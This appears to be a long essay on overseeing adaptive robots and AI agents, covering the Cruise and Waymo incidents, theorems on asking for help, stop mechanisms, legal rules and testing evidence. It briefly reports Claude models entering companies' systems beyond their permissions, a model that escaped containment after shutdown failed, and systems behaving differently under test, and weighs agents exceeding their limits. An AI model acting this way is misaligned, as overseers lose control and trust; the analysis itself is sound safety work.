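Suppose the inspection robot walks towards an edge at 1 metre a second, and its backup can slow it by 2 metres a second every second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, so the monitor switches to the backup 0.3 metres from the edge. If damage cuts the robot's braking to a quarter of that, it needs a full metre. The monitor still switches at 0.3 metres, because that distance was based on the old dynamics, and the robot goes over the edge. Designers could assume the weaker braking from the start, but the robot would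 then have to walk at half the speed to keep the same margin.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Its operator, Cruise (2024), published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman first, throwing her in front of the taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h) and stopped within two seconds. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h) and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

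Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi's software could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by pulling over to the outermost lane, depending on where the car was hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. It therefore classed a frontal collision as a side collision and selected the pullover response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting that position.

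The fallback was simple and fixed in advance, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car. The software also chose it using the same faulty picture of the scene that made a fallback necessary. Such a manoeuvre aims to bring the car to a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the risk is at best relatively low, and argues that after a collision a car should establish where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it, before it moves. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

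A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body made a wheel slip, and the mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggered another stop. The software never recognised that anyone was under the car. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). A simple measurement that does not depend on the main model can therefore be useful even if it cannot identify the problem.

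Help is of little use if the agent takes an irreversible action before the help arrives. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks the taxi should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

### What theorems about asking for help assume

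Some of the strongest guarantees for agents in unknown worlds rely on a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns a probability to every world model in a very large set and updates it as evidence comes in. With a pessimism level $\beta$ of 0.95, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95%, then follows the policy whose worst case across those models is best.

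At each step, the agent also estimates how well the mentor would do, using one randomly drawn model of the world and one of the mentor. The agent hands control to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls towards zero.

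Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $w_E$ be the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The proof works because no observation can distinguish this pessimistic model from the true one until $E$ happens. While the model remains in the agent's set, any policy that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. Designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but the model set must be able to represent it. The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999.

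The theorem also assumes that the true world is in the agent's set of models and that the mentor can act at any step. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's choices can be computed only for very simple sets of models. In an emergency, even lying down can be unprecedented, as limping is, for a robot that has never done it with a broken leg. If all its options have a worst-case value of zero, the robot calls the mentor, and the theorem provides no alternative if the mentor cannot answer.

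*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a list of possible worlds. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

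Their first result is that the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfect mentor, if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as $T$ grows. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one right and one wrong action, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. The agent asks about only 100 of them and guesses in the rest. Over a million steps, it guesses wrong about half a million times. Each wrong guess adds only 0.0025% to the risk on average, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about four in a million.

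The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and whenever its situation is far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero, but possibly very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, $T$ must become about four trillion times as large to halve the main term in the bound on that share.

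Plaut and colleagues also assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the loss in safety being at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. But the walkway may look almost the same to a robot before and after its leg breaks, even though the right action changes completely. The assumption can hold only if the description of the situation includes the leg's condition, and the robot must notice the break to know that it should ask the mentor.

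*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. All these theorems compare the agent's performance with its mentor's, so they guarantee little if the operator has never seen the fault either. They also assume that the mentor answers immediately. Neither the inspection robot nor the rover can count on that, so each needs something safe to do while it waits.

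### Does uncertainty always favour doing nothing?

If help is slow and the model is doubtful, stopping may seem the obvious choice. Suppose a plan costs nothing if the model is right and 100 if it is wrong. If the chance of error is $p$, the plan's expected cost is $100p$. When stopping costs $c$, the plan is worth taking only if

$$p < \frac{c}{100}$$

If stopping does 1 unit of harm, as it might for the robot on the walkway, the agent should act on its plan only when the chance of error is under 1%. If stopping does 40 units, as it might for the rover on the sliding slope, the limit is 40%. With a 20% chance of error, the robot should stop and the rover should carry out its plan. So uncertainty does not always favour inaction, though even a small doubt justifies stopping when stopping does little harm.

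The right amount of pessimism depends on how much the agent would lose by stopping, so a fixed level gets some of these decisions wrong. Suppose an agent plans like Cohen and Hutter's, with $\beta = 0.95$, but has no mentor, and an error means a loss of 100. If the chance of error is 3% and stopping means a loss of 1, the agent ignores the unfavourable model and carries on, with an expected loss of 3. If the chance of error is 6% and stopping means a loss of 40, it includes that model and stops, losing 40 to avoid an expected loss of 6.

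The two decisions also require different precision. The rover only has to estimate whether its chance of error is above or below 40%. The robot would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, which would be difficult with an ensemble that understates its errors as badly as the one Singh tested. The robot should therefore stop unless it has strong evidence for the plan.

A better argument for stopping is that it can give the rover time to learn. Suppose the rover can find out whether its model is right by pausing, at a loss of 1. If the model is right, the rover carries out the plan. If not, it stops for good, at a loss of 40. With a 20% chance that the model is wrong, the expected loss is $1 + 0.2 \times 40 = 9$, compared with 20 for acting immediately and 40 for stopping for good immediately. This holds only if the rover does not slide further during the pause.

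The calculations above assume that the loss from stopping is known, but a faulty model may be wrong about that too. Suppose the inspection robot's plan has a 10% chance of error, for an expected loss of 10, and its model puts the loss from lying down at 1. If there is really a 20% chance that the robot will come to rest beside a leak, for a loss of 60, then lying down has an expected loss of 12.8 and the plan is the better choice.

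This reply shows that no rule should treat stopping as automatically safe, but the results of lying down are still easier to predict than those of the long limp to the stairs. Without relying on the agent's model, designers can also estimate the harm from stopping, for example from records of where robots have stopped and what happened next.

The reply is most persuasive when the model has no variable for the hazard, such as a gas leak. The robot will rate lying down beside the leak as safe, however well it predicts its own movements. A gas sensor that can overrule the planner might help more than a better model of walking.

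## Human oversight when adaptation outpaces review

A person who smells solvent can recognise a danger that an inspection robot's model has no variable for. People also know things the robot may not, such as whether a walkway serves as an escape route. But an operator may need a minute to take over, and a robot that replans ten times a second makes 600 plans in that time. Nobody can check them all, so people have to make decisions that stay useful for longer than a single plan.

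### Four forms of oversight

People can approve each action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent with the power to interrupt, approve limits in advance, or review its behaviour afterwards. Limits approved in advance define an operating envelope, the set of states and actions within which the agent may act without asking. Each form makes different demands on the person responsible:

| Form | What the person must see | What the person must understand | What the person must do | Time available |
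|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The situation and the proposed action | What the action will probably cause | Accept or refuse | As long as the agent can safely wait |
| Supervising | The agent's behaviour as it happens | When that behaviour is becoming dangerous | Interrupt or take control | From the first visible sign to the point of no return |
| Approving limits | The intended use, test results and known faults | Which states and actions are safe, and how the agent might leave them | Set the limits and decide who may change them | Weeks or months |
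| Reviewing afterwards | Records of observations, predictions, actions and updates | Why the agent acted as it did | Correct, restrict or withdraw the agent | Hours or months, but only after any harm |

If the robot replans a tenth of a second after asking for approval, the plan on the operator's screen may no longer be the one it would carry out. The operator therefore has to approve something that stays the same between plans, such as a destination or putting weight on the damaged leg.

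Supervision requires attention through long periods when nothing happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor who has watched a robot inspect valves without incident for months may be slow to notice when it starts to limp.

People who approve an agent's limits in advance have plenty of time, but they do not know what the emergency will be. Reviewers learn what it was only afterward, too late to prevent the first accident. They can still protect the rest of a fleet, provided the agent recorded how it changed its world model as well as what it did.

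### How quickly people take over

Most measurements of takeover times come from driving simulators, in which a car drives itself until it asks the driver to take the wheel. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or looking away from the road, and responded faster when the situation was more urgent. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers had no deadline and took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take control.

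Holding the wheel is not the same as being in control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation handed the car back. The table compares these times with those of the machines in earlier experiments and examples:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The inspection robot chooses a new plan | 0.1 seconds |
| A driver takes the wheel | About 3 seconds on average, sometimes more than 20 |
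| A driver steadies the steering | 35 to 40 seconds |
| A damaged robotic wrist adapts, after earlier training on similar damage | About a minute |
| A simulated four-legged robot retrains after its motors slow down | About 4 minutes on average |

A supervisor could interrupt four minutes of retraining, but could not judge individual plans. Even interrupting helps only if the whole sequence is fast enough:

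$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{no return}}$$

Suppose an alarm takes 1 second to go off, the operator responds in 3 seconds and the robot needs 1 second to lie down. At half a metre a second, the robot walks 2 metres before it begins to lie down. If there is a gap in the walkway 1 metre ahead, the robot reaches it before the operator responds.

The driving studies probably overstate how well people would take over in a novel emergency. Volunteers in a simulator generally expect something to happen, and the car they take back handles normally. An operator who takes over a robot with a broken leg has to learn how it now moves, and may be no better at this than the robot. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare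 them. An operator who drives the robot only when something has gone wrong gets little of that practice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

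Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Signals had started failing by noon, but requests did not rise far above their usual level until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

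The number of stops overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, according to Waymo. It also doesn't measure how long each stop lasted. At a city hearing the following March, company representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

City agencies described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of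 the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

More remote staff would not have solved every problem. At about 2:20 p.m., well before requests surged, a Waymo car was blocking traffic near the burning substation that had caused the power cut, and firefighters had to move it. But the surge exposes a weakness in asking for help that does not appear when only one agent needs it.

Suppose a city has 800 driverless cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the other cars. On average, eight need help at once, and more than 20 do so less than one ten-thousandth of the time, so 20 remote staff seem like plenty. If a power cut means each car needs help 10% of the time, about 80 need it at once, and most have to wait. Waiting cars can also hold up other traffic, which may create more unusual situations and more requests.

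Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. A signal typically takes 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way, which is fast enough, but human attention was scarce during the power cut.

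It is unclear how scarce human oversight normally is. Seven autonomous vehicle companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none revealed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could at once cut power and phone connections, block roads and increase the need for ambulances.

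Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. It has since added an alert for surges in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking an area replaces many decisions about single junctions with one decision about the whole area. This saves human attention, but a mistake in that decision would affect every car there.

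California also adopted rule changes on 28 April 2026, with the emergency provisions taking effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A company could meet both deadlines and still fail to move a car stuck in traffic. San Francisco's agencies therefore want companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test them in exercises with the city.

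### An aircraft that acts for its pilot

Engineers sometimes let a machine act without approval because its operator cannot act in time. For example, a fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A warning cannot help if the pilot is unconscious. According to US Air Force figures, such crashes accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

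In 2014, the Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

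The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they tend to switch off a system that keeps interfering. Auto GCAS therefore waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn, and his F-16 dived at high speed. His instructor radioed him to recover, but it was the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that pulled it out of the dive. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. That is strong evidence that it works when a pilot cannot respond, although the count leaves out failures and unnecessary activations.

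Auto GCAS's success does not show that a learning agent could safely have the same authority. The system handles one familiar hazard with one rehearsed manoeuvre, and its designers know how an F-16 normally flies. If damage kept the aircraft from pulling up as hard as usual, the system might start its recovery too late, like the inspection robot whose backup relied on working brakes. People oversee Auto GCAS mostly in advance, by deciding when it may act and testing it in flight. The pilot's veto is still useful when the system acts by mistake, provided the pilot is conscious.

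### What people approve when an agent rewrites its policy

Approving an agent usually means approving one version, with particular weights and test results. If the agent retrains after a fault, the approved version is no longer in control. People can approve the new policy, the procedure that produces new policies, or limits on any policy the agent might learn.

Reviewers need to test the new policy before approving it, but a robot that has retrained for four minutes on a damaged walkway has nowhere safe to test it. The robot could test the policy in its world model, but the model may contain the same errors that training exploited. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's evidence about a policy depends on the model being sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation. They also warn that a policy trained in imagination can keep biases from its world model after it stops using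 the model. The robot therefore has to retrain the policy after the model is corrected.

An updated world model still needs testing, even if people can read it. A person can read the program that Schema's agent writes as its world model, but not the numerical weights of most others. In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, Tran (2026) describes JEPA, an especially opaque family of models that learn to predict abstract representations instead of images. Each prediction is a list of numbers, with no built-in way to tell what it means. Tran suggests that regulators may have to rely less on tests before release and more on product recalls, legal liability and monitors that can intervene.

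Limiting the size of an update also gives less protection than it might seem. A new policy could choose the same action as the old one in 99.9% of situations but a different action when the robot must decide whether to lie down, and an average measure of change would barely reflect the difference.

If people approve the update procedure, they decide what data the agent may learn from, which parts it may change, and which tests a new version must pass before it takes control. The agent can then update itself faster than people could review each change. But the tests need to cover the fault. If none of them involves a broken leg, a new policy can pass them all and still let a robot with a broken leg fall.

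Limits enforced from outside the policy still apply after it is retrained. A separate controller could cap the robot's speed or keep it away from an edge, whatever commands the new policy outputs. NASA limited the adaptive part of its moon rocket's controller in a similar way. However, even with a speed cap, a robot on three legs could still fall.

Returning to the last approved version after a bad update can be dangerous if conditions have changed. Operators often plan for this kind of rollback, and it works well for software whose surroundings have stayed the same. The inspection robot's leg, however, would still be damaged after a rollback, so the old policy may be more dangerous than the new one.

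Training runs are easier to control than a rover on a sliding slope because a reviewer can usually delay a run until its safety documents are ready, while the rover cannot wait. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as something the company is still working towards.

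### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, resist the tendency to over-trust its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also have a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

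The Act sets no maximum response time for human oversight. A provider could argue that human supervision is effective for a system that takes minutes to cause harm. For a system that replans ten times a second, "effective" oversight would have to mean limits or automatic safeguards that people approved beforehand.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. A robot that avoids a staircase because its model wrongly rates the stairs as dangerous will collect no data that could correct the error. It is unclear how far the article covers such a case, because it refers to biased outputs and not to wrong predictions in general.

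Under Article 43, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the rules. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

As passed, the Act applied these duties to listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in gas and electricity supply, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, so it would not directly settle how robotaxis should behave in a power cut.

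US medical device law has a more detailed version of the same idea. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks for a list of the intended modifications, a description of the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

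Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain software that detects an irregular heartbeat. The manufacturer's plan could specify the new data, the minimum accuracy for each group of patients, and what happens if the new version fails. The plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals. But the device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends that changes be specific enough to verify and validate.

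These plans suit foreseeable changes, such as adjusting to a new sensor, better than novel emergencies. If a plan describes each change precisely enough for a regulator to assess it, it probably leaves out the change that an unforeseen fault requires. If it permits whatever the agent might need to learn, the regulator has little to assess. For example, a robot manufacturer could reasonably seek approval for recalibrating a worn motor, and specify that the robot must lie down if recalibration fails. A plan that lets the robot relearn to walk after any damage would be much harder to approve.

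### When is it safe to stop?

A stop button has to work quickly and leave the system in a safe state. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop them. Model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts if the central system goes down.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule decides to act. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. A faster halt shortens only the last part of such a delay. It helps most when monitoring is also fast and someone has clear authority to stop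 a job without waiting for a meeting.

For a research job, 35 seconds may be quick enough to prevent much of the possible harm, but a robot that replans ten times a second makes 350 plans in that time and may fall long before the 35 seconds are up.

Stopping everything when the control system fails makes sense for research computing, where an idle job mostly wastes time and money, but it could be disastrous elsewhere. If every robotaxi stopped whenever it lost contact with its control centre, a citywide communications failure would leave cars blocking the streets when ambulances needed them. An F-16 has no safe way to stop in the air. Even a legged robot may collapse if someone cuts power to its motors, so its stop command has to start a controlled movement that the damaged body can still perform.

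Halting an agent also does not undo what it has already done. If a software agent has opened one valve and was about to close another, stopping it between the two steps could leave the plant in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent work in steps that are each safe to stop after, or by having a separate controller return the plant to a safe condition.

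Stopping is therefore safest when the system will remain harmless without further control, no half-finished action needs completing, and nobody depends on it moving. These conditions can change while it waits. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Stopping was safe at first, but once their batteries died, the cars could not move out of the way by themselves.

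The number of machines also matters. After the December power cut, Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the people helping it treat each car separately. One stopped car may pose little risk, but whoever approves stopping as a fallback for a whole fleet needs to consider what happens if every car stops at once.

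### Should an agent ever leave its limits?

The case for fixed limits is strong when adaptation outpaces review. People can examine them before the emergency, when they have time, and a simple controller can enforce them as fast as the agent acts. The limits also do not depend on the agent's assessment of its situation. A technical barrier could have stopped the Claude models that entered real companies' systems, regardless of how they assessed where they were or what they were allowed to do.

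The main objection is that people set limits with known situations in mind. A rule that the inspection robot must never exceed half a metre a second may protect workers on an ordinary day but trap the robot beside spreading vapour in an emergency. A rule that keeps it on marked walkways may prevent it from clearing the only escape route. In a truly new emergency, obeying every limit could be the most harmful choice available, and nobody would know this until the emergency happened.

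Human professionals already have some freedom to break rules. Under US aviation regulations, a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from flight rules as far as needed to handle it, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. Someone could argue for extending this freedom to machines on the grounds that a capable agent should not have to crash to obey a rule its writers would gladly have suspended.

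Pilots are allowed to break rules in an emergency, but they have passed demanding tests of judgement, can notice things that no designer listed, and usually share the danger with their passengers. An agent would decide whether an emergency justifies exceeding its limits using the same world model that the emergency may have made wrong. Giving agents this exception could also make the limits ineffective, because any mistaken belief in an emergency would release the agent from them.

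Suppose one mission in 10,000 really requires the agent to exceed its limits. The agent recognises 99% of such cases, but also exceeds its limits by mistake in 0.1% of other missions. Over 10,000 missions it exceeds its limits about 11 times, and about ten of those are mistakes. Allowing this might still be worthwhile. If exceeding the limits in the real case prevents a loss of 1,000 and each mistake causes a loss of 10, the agent prevents an expected loss of 990 and causes one of about 100. If each mistake causes a loss of 200, because the agent may injure someone, the expected loss from mistakes rises to about 2,000 and the agent should stay within its limits.

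By this calculation, the agent's freedom depends on who its mistakes would harm. A rover with nobody nearby risks mainly itself and its mission, so its operators might reasonably let it exceed its usual limits on wheel speed or tilt when staying put means certain loss. A robot above chemical pipes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. In both cases, nobody can measure the agent's false-alarm rate in situations nobody has imagined, and the rate measured in familiar tests could greatly underestimate it.

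Designers can avoid some of this conflict by approving more than one set of limits. The inspection robot's normal limits might be half a metre a second and marked walkways only, while a wider emergency set would let it move faster or leave the walkways. An operator, a fire officer or an independent gas sensor could unlock the wider set, but the planner could only request it. California's emergency orders work partly like this, because officials outside the company can change where its cars may drive.

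This arrangement will still fail if an emergency requires an action outside even the wider limits, or if nobody can unlock them in time. Staff on Earth, for example, would have to give the rover any wider permission before its wheel failed, because a request sent during the slide would reach them too late. If a mistaken exception would harm other people, accepting an occasional failure is probably better than letting the agent grant itself exceptions.

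## What evidence could justify trust before the event

Anyone who gives an agent authority to act in a novel emergency has to decide beforehand how far to trust it. Tests are the obvious evidence, but testers can't stage these emergencies because nobody has thought of them yet.

If an agent's true failure rate is $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is just under 5%, so 300 failure-free trials rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials.

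The calculation assumes that the trials come from the same source as the situations the agent will meet. Suppose one emergency in ten is unlike anything in the tests. For the other nine, 300 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The trials give no bound for the tenth, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9%. A million more trials of the same kind would not bring that bound below 10%.

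The trials also have to be independent. If testers run the inspection robot 30 times with each of ten faults, and it gets the same result every time for a given fault, the 300 trials count as only ten. Ten successes rule out a failure rate above 26% at 95% confidence, but only if the testers picked the faults at random from those that will occur.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving. If a car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably (with about 63% confidence) below one per million miles on similar roads. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million such miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold, even though the car is the same.

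Incident records can at least show how often new kinds of event occur. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next event is of a new kind as roughly the share of recorded events whose kind appears only once. If a fleet of robots has logged 200 faults, and 12 of them are of kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next fault is of a new kind is about 6%. This estimate doesn't show how well the robots will handle new faults, and it may fail if the fleet moves to a different plant.

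### Withholding the novelty

Testers can better judge how an agent would handle a novel emergency if they hide some kinds of novelty from its builders. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, some teams invented novelties and others built agents, which then faced novelties their builders had not seen. A company that knows of ten kinds of fault could similarly train ten versions of its robot, leaving a different kind out of each version's training, and test each version on the kind left out.

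Hidden tests chosen by a random split of the data can include near-copies of training situations, so an agent may succeed by memorising. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for tests whose routes, maps, objects, dynamics or other agents do not overlap with the training data. For a robot with a broken leg, results for unfamiliar dynamics are the most relevant.

Withheld tests are much better evidence than ordinary ones, but the sample size is the number of kinds of novelty tested, and few kinds are available. Success on ten hidden kinds gives the same weak limit of 26% on the failure rate, and a limit of 1% would take success on about 300. A kind also stops being hidden once the builders learn why their agent failed on it, and testers can include only kinds they have imagined. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its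 release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They add that an AI system might recognise features found only in tests and behave differently when it sees them.

Tests are more useful when the claim is modest. If lying down causes serious harm one time in fifty, the robot can justify limping instead by showing that limping causes serious harm less often. 149 limping trials without serious harm would show this with 95% confidence, and a company could run that many for each fault it can stage.

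### From predictions to real operation

A test result also has to concern the right thing. Wang and colleagues sort safety evidence into four levels, shown here with examples for the inspection robot:

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predictions and their uncertainty | The robot predicts how far a weak leg will bend | It chooses a plan for which the prediction is wrong |
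| Planning | How the agent ranks plans | It prefers lying down when that is safer | None of the plans it considers is safe |
| Behaviour | What happens when it acts | It lies down without hitting a pipe | A different fault needs a different response |
| Operational | Monitoring, intervention, recovery and updates | An alarm stops it in time, and still does after an update | A later update breaks the alarm |

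An agent that succeeds at one level may still fail at the next. For example, Domberg and Schildbach ran an experiment in which prediction errors exposed anomalies. Wang and colleagues count it as operational evidence that an agent can detect trouble, but it is not evidence that the agent can recover. Two alarms can also have the same accuracy score even if one always goes off too late to prevent a fall.

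Testing at every level needs a way to judge whether the agent did well. If the test relies on a simulator that does not model gas, a robot that lies down in solvent vapour will pass.

To connect predictions with decisions, Wang and colleagues propose scoring the same set of plans twice, once in the agent's world model and once in an independent simulator or a controlled test site. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the agent's model selects and $\tau^*$ is the best feasible plan according to the reference, the loss is

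$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is a plan's value according to the reference. They would also record every dangerous plan that the model rated as safe. They found no established protocol of this kind.

The survey, which is not presented as exhaustive, covers 163 works from a search that ran to September 2026. None of the evaluation resources it examined measured all five of the following: a model's internal state, its ranking of alternatives, physical harm, the speed of intervention, and the ability to undo updates. The survey found very little evidence on repeated updates, the kind most relevant to an agent that keeps retraining itself.

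### When the estimate is unsound

Few designers can run three million trials, so claims of very low risk usually rest on a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such claims deserve suspicion. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe $X$ if the argument behind it, $A$, is sound. The probability we need is

$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

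Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and failure would then be 10% likely, the total chance of failure is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the model is unsound. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged.

Ord and colleagues give an example in which an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total probability rises to just over one in a million. They think a flaw rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. They cite a statistical estimate suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in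 the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. In a talk, a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger, so the figure cannot be used as the actual probability of disaster.

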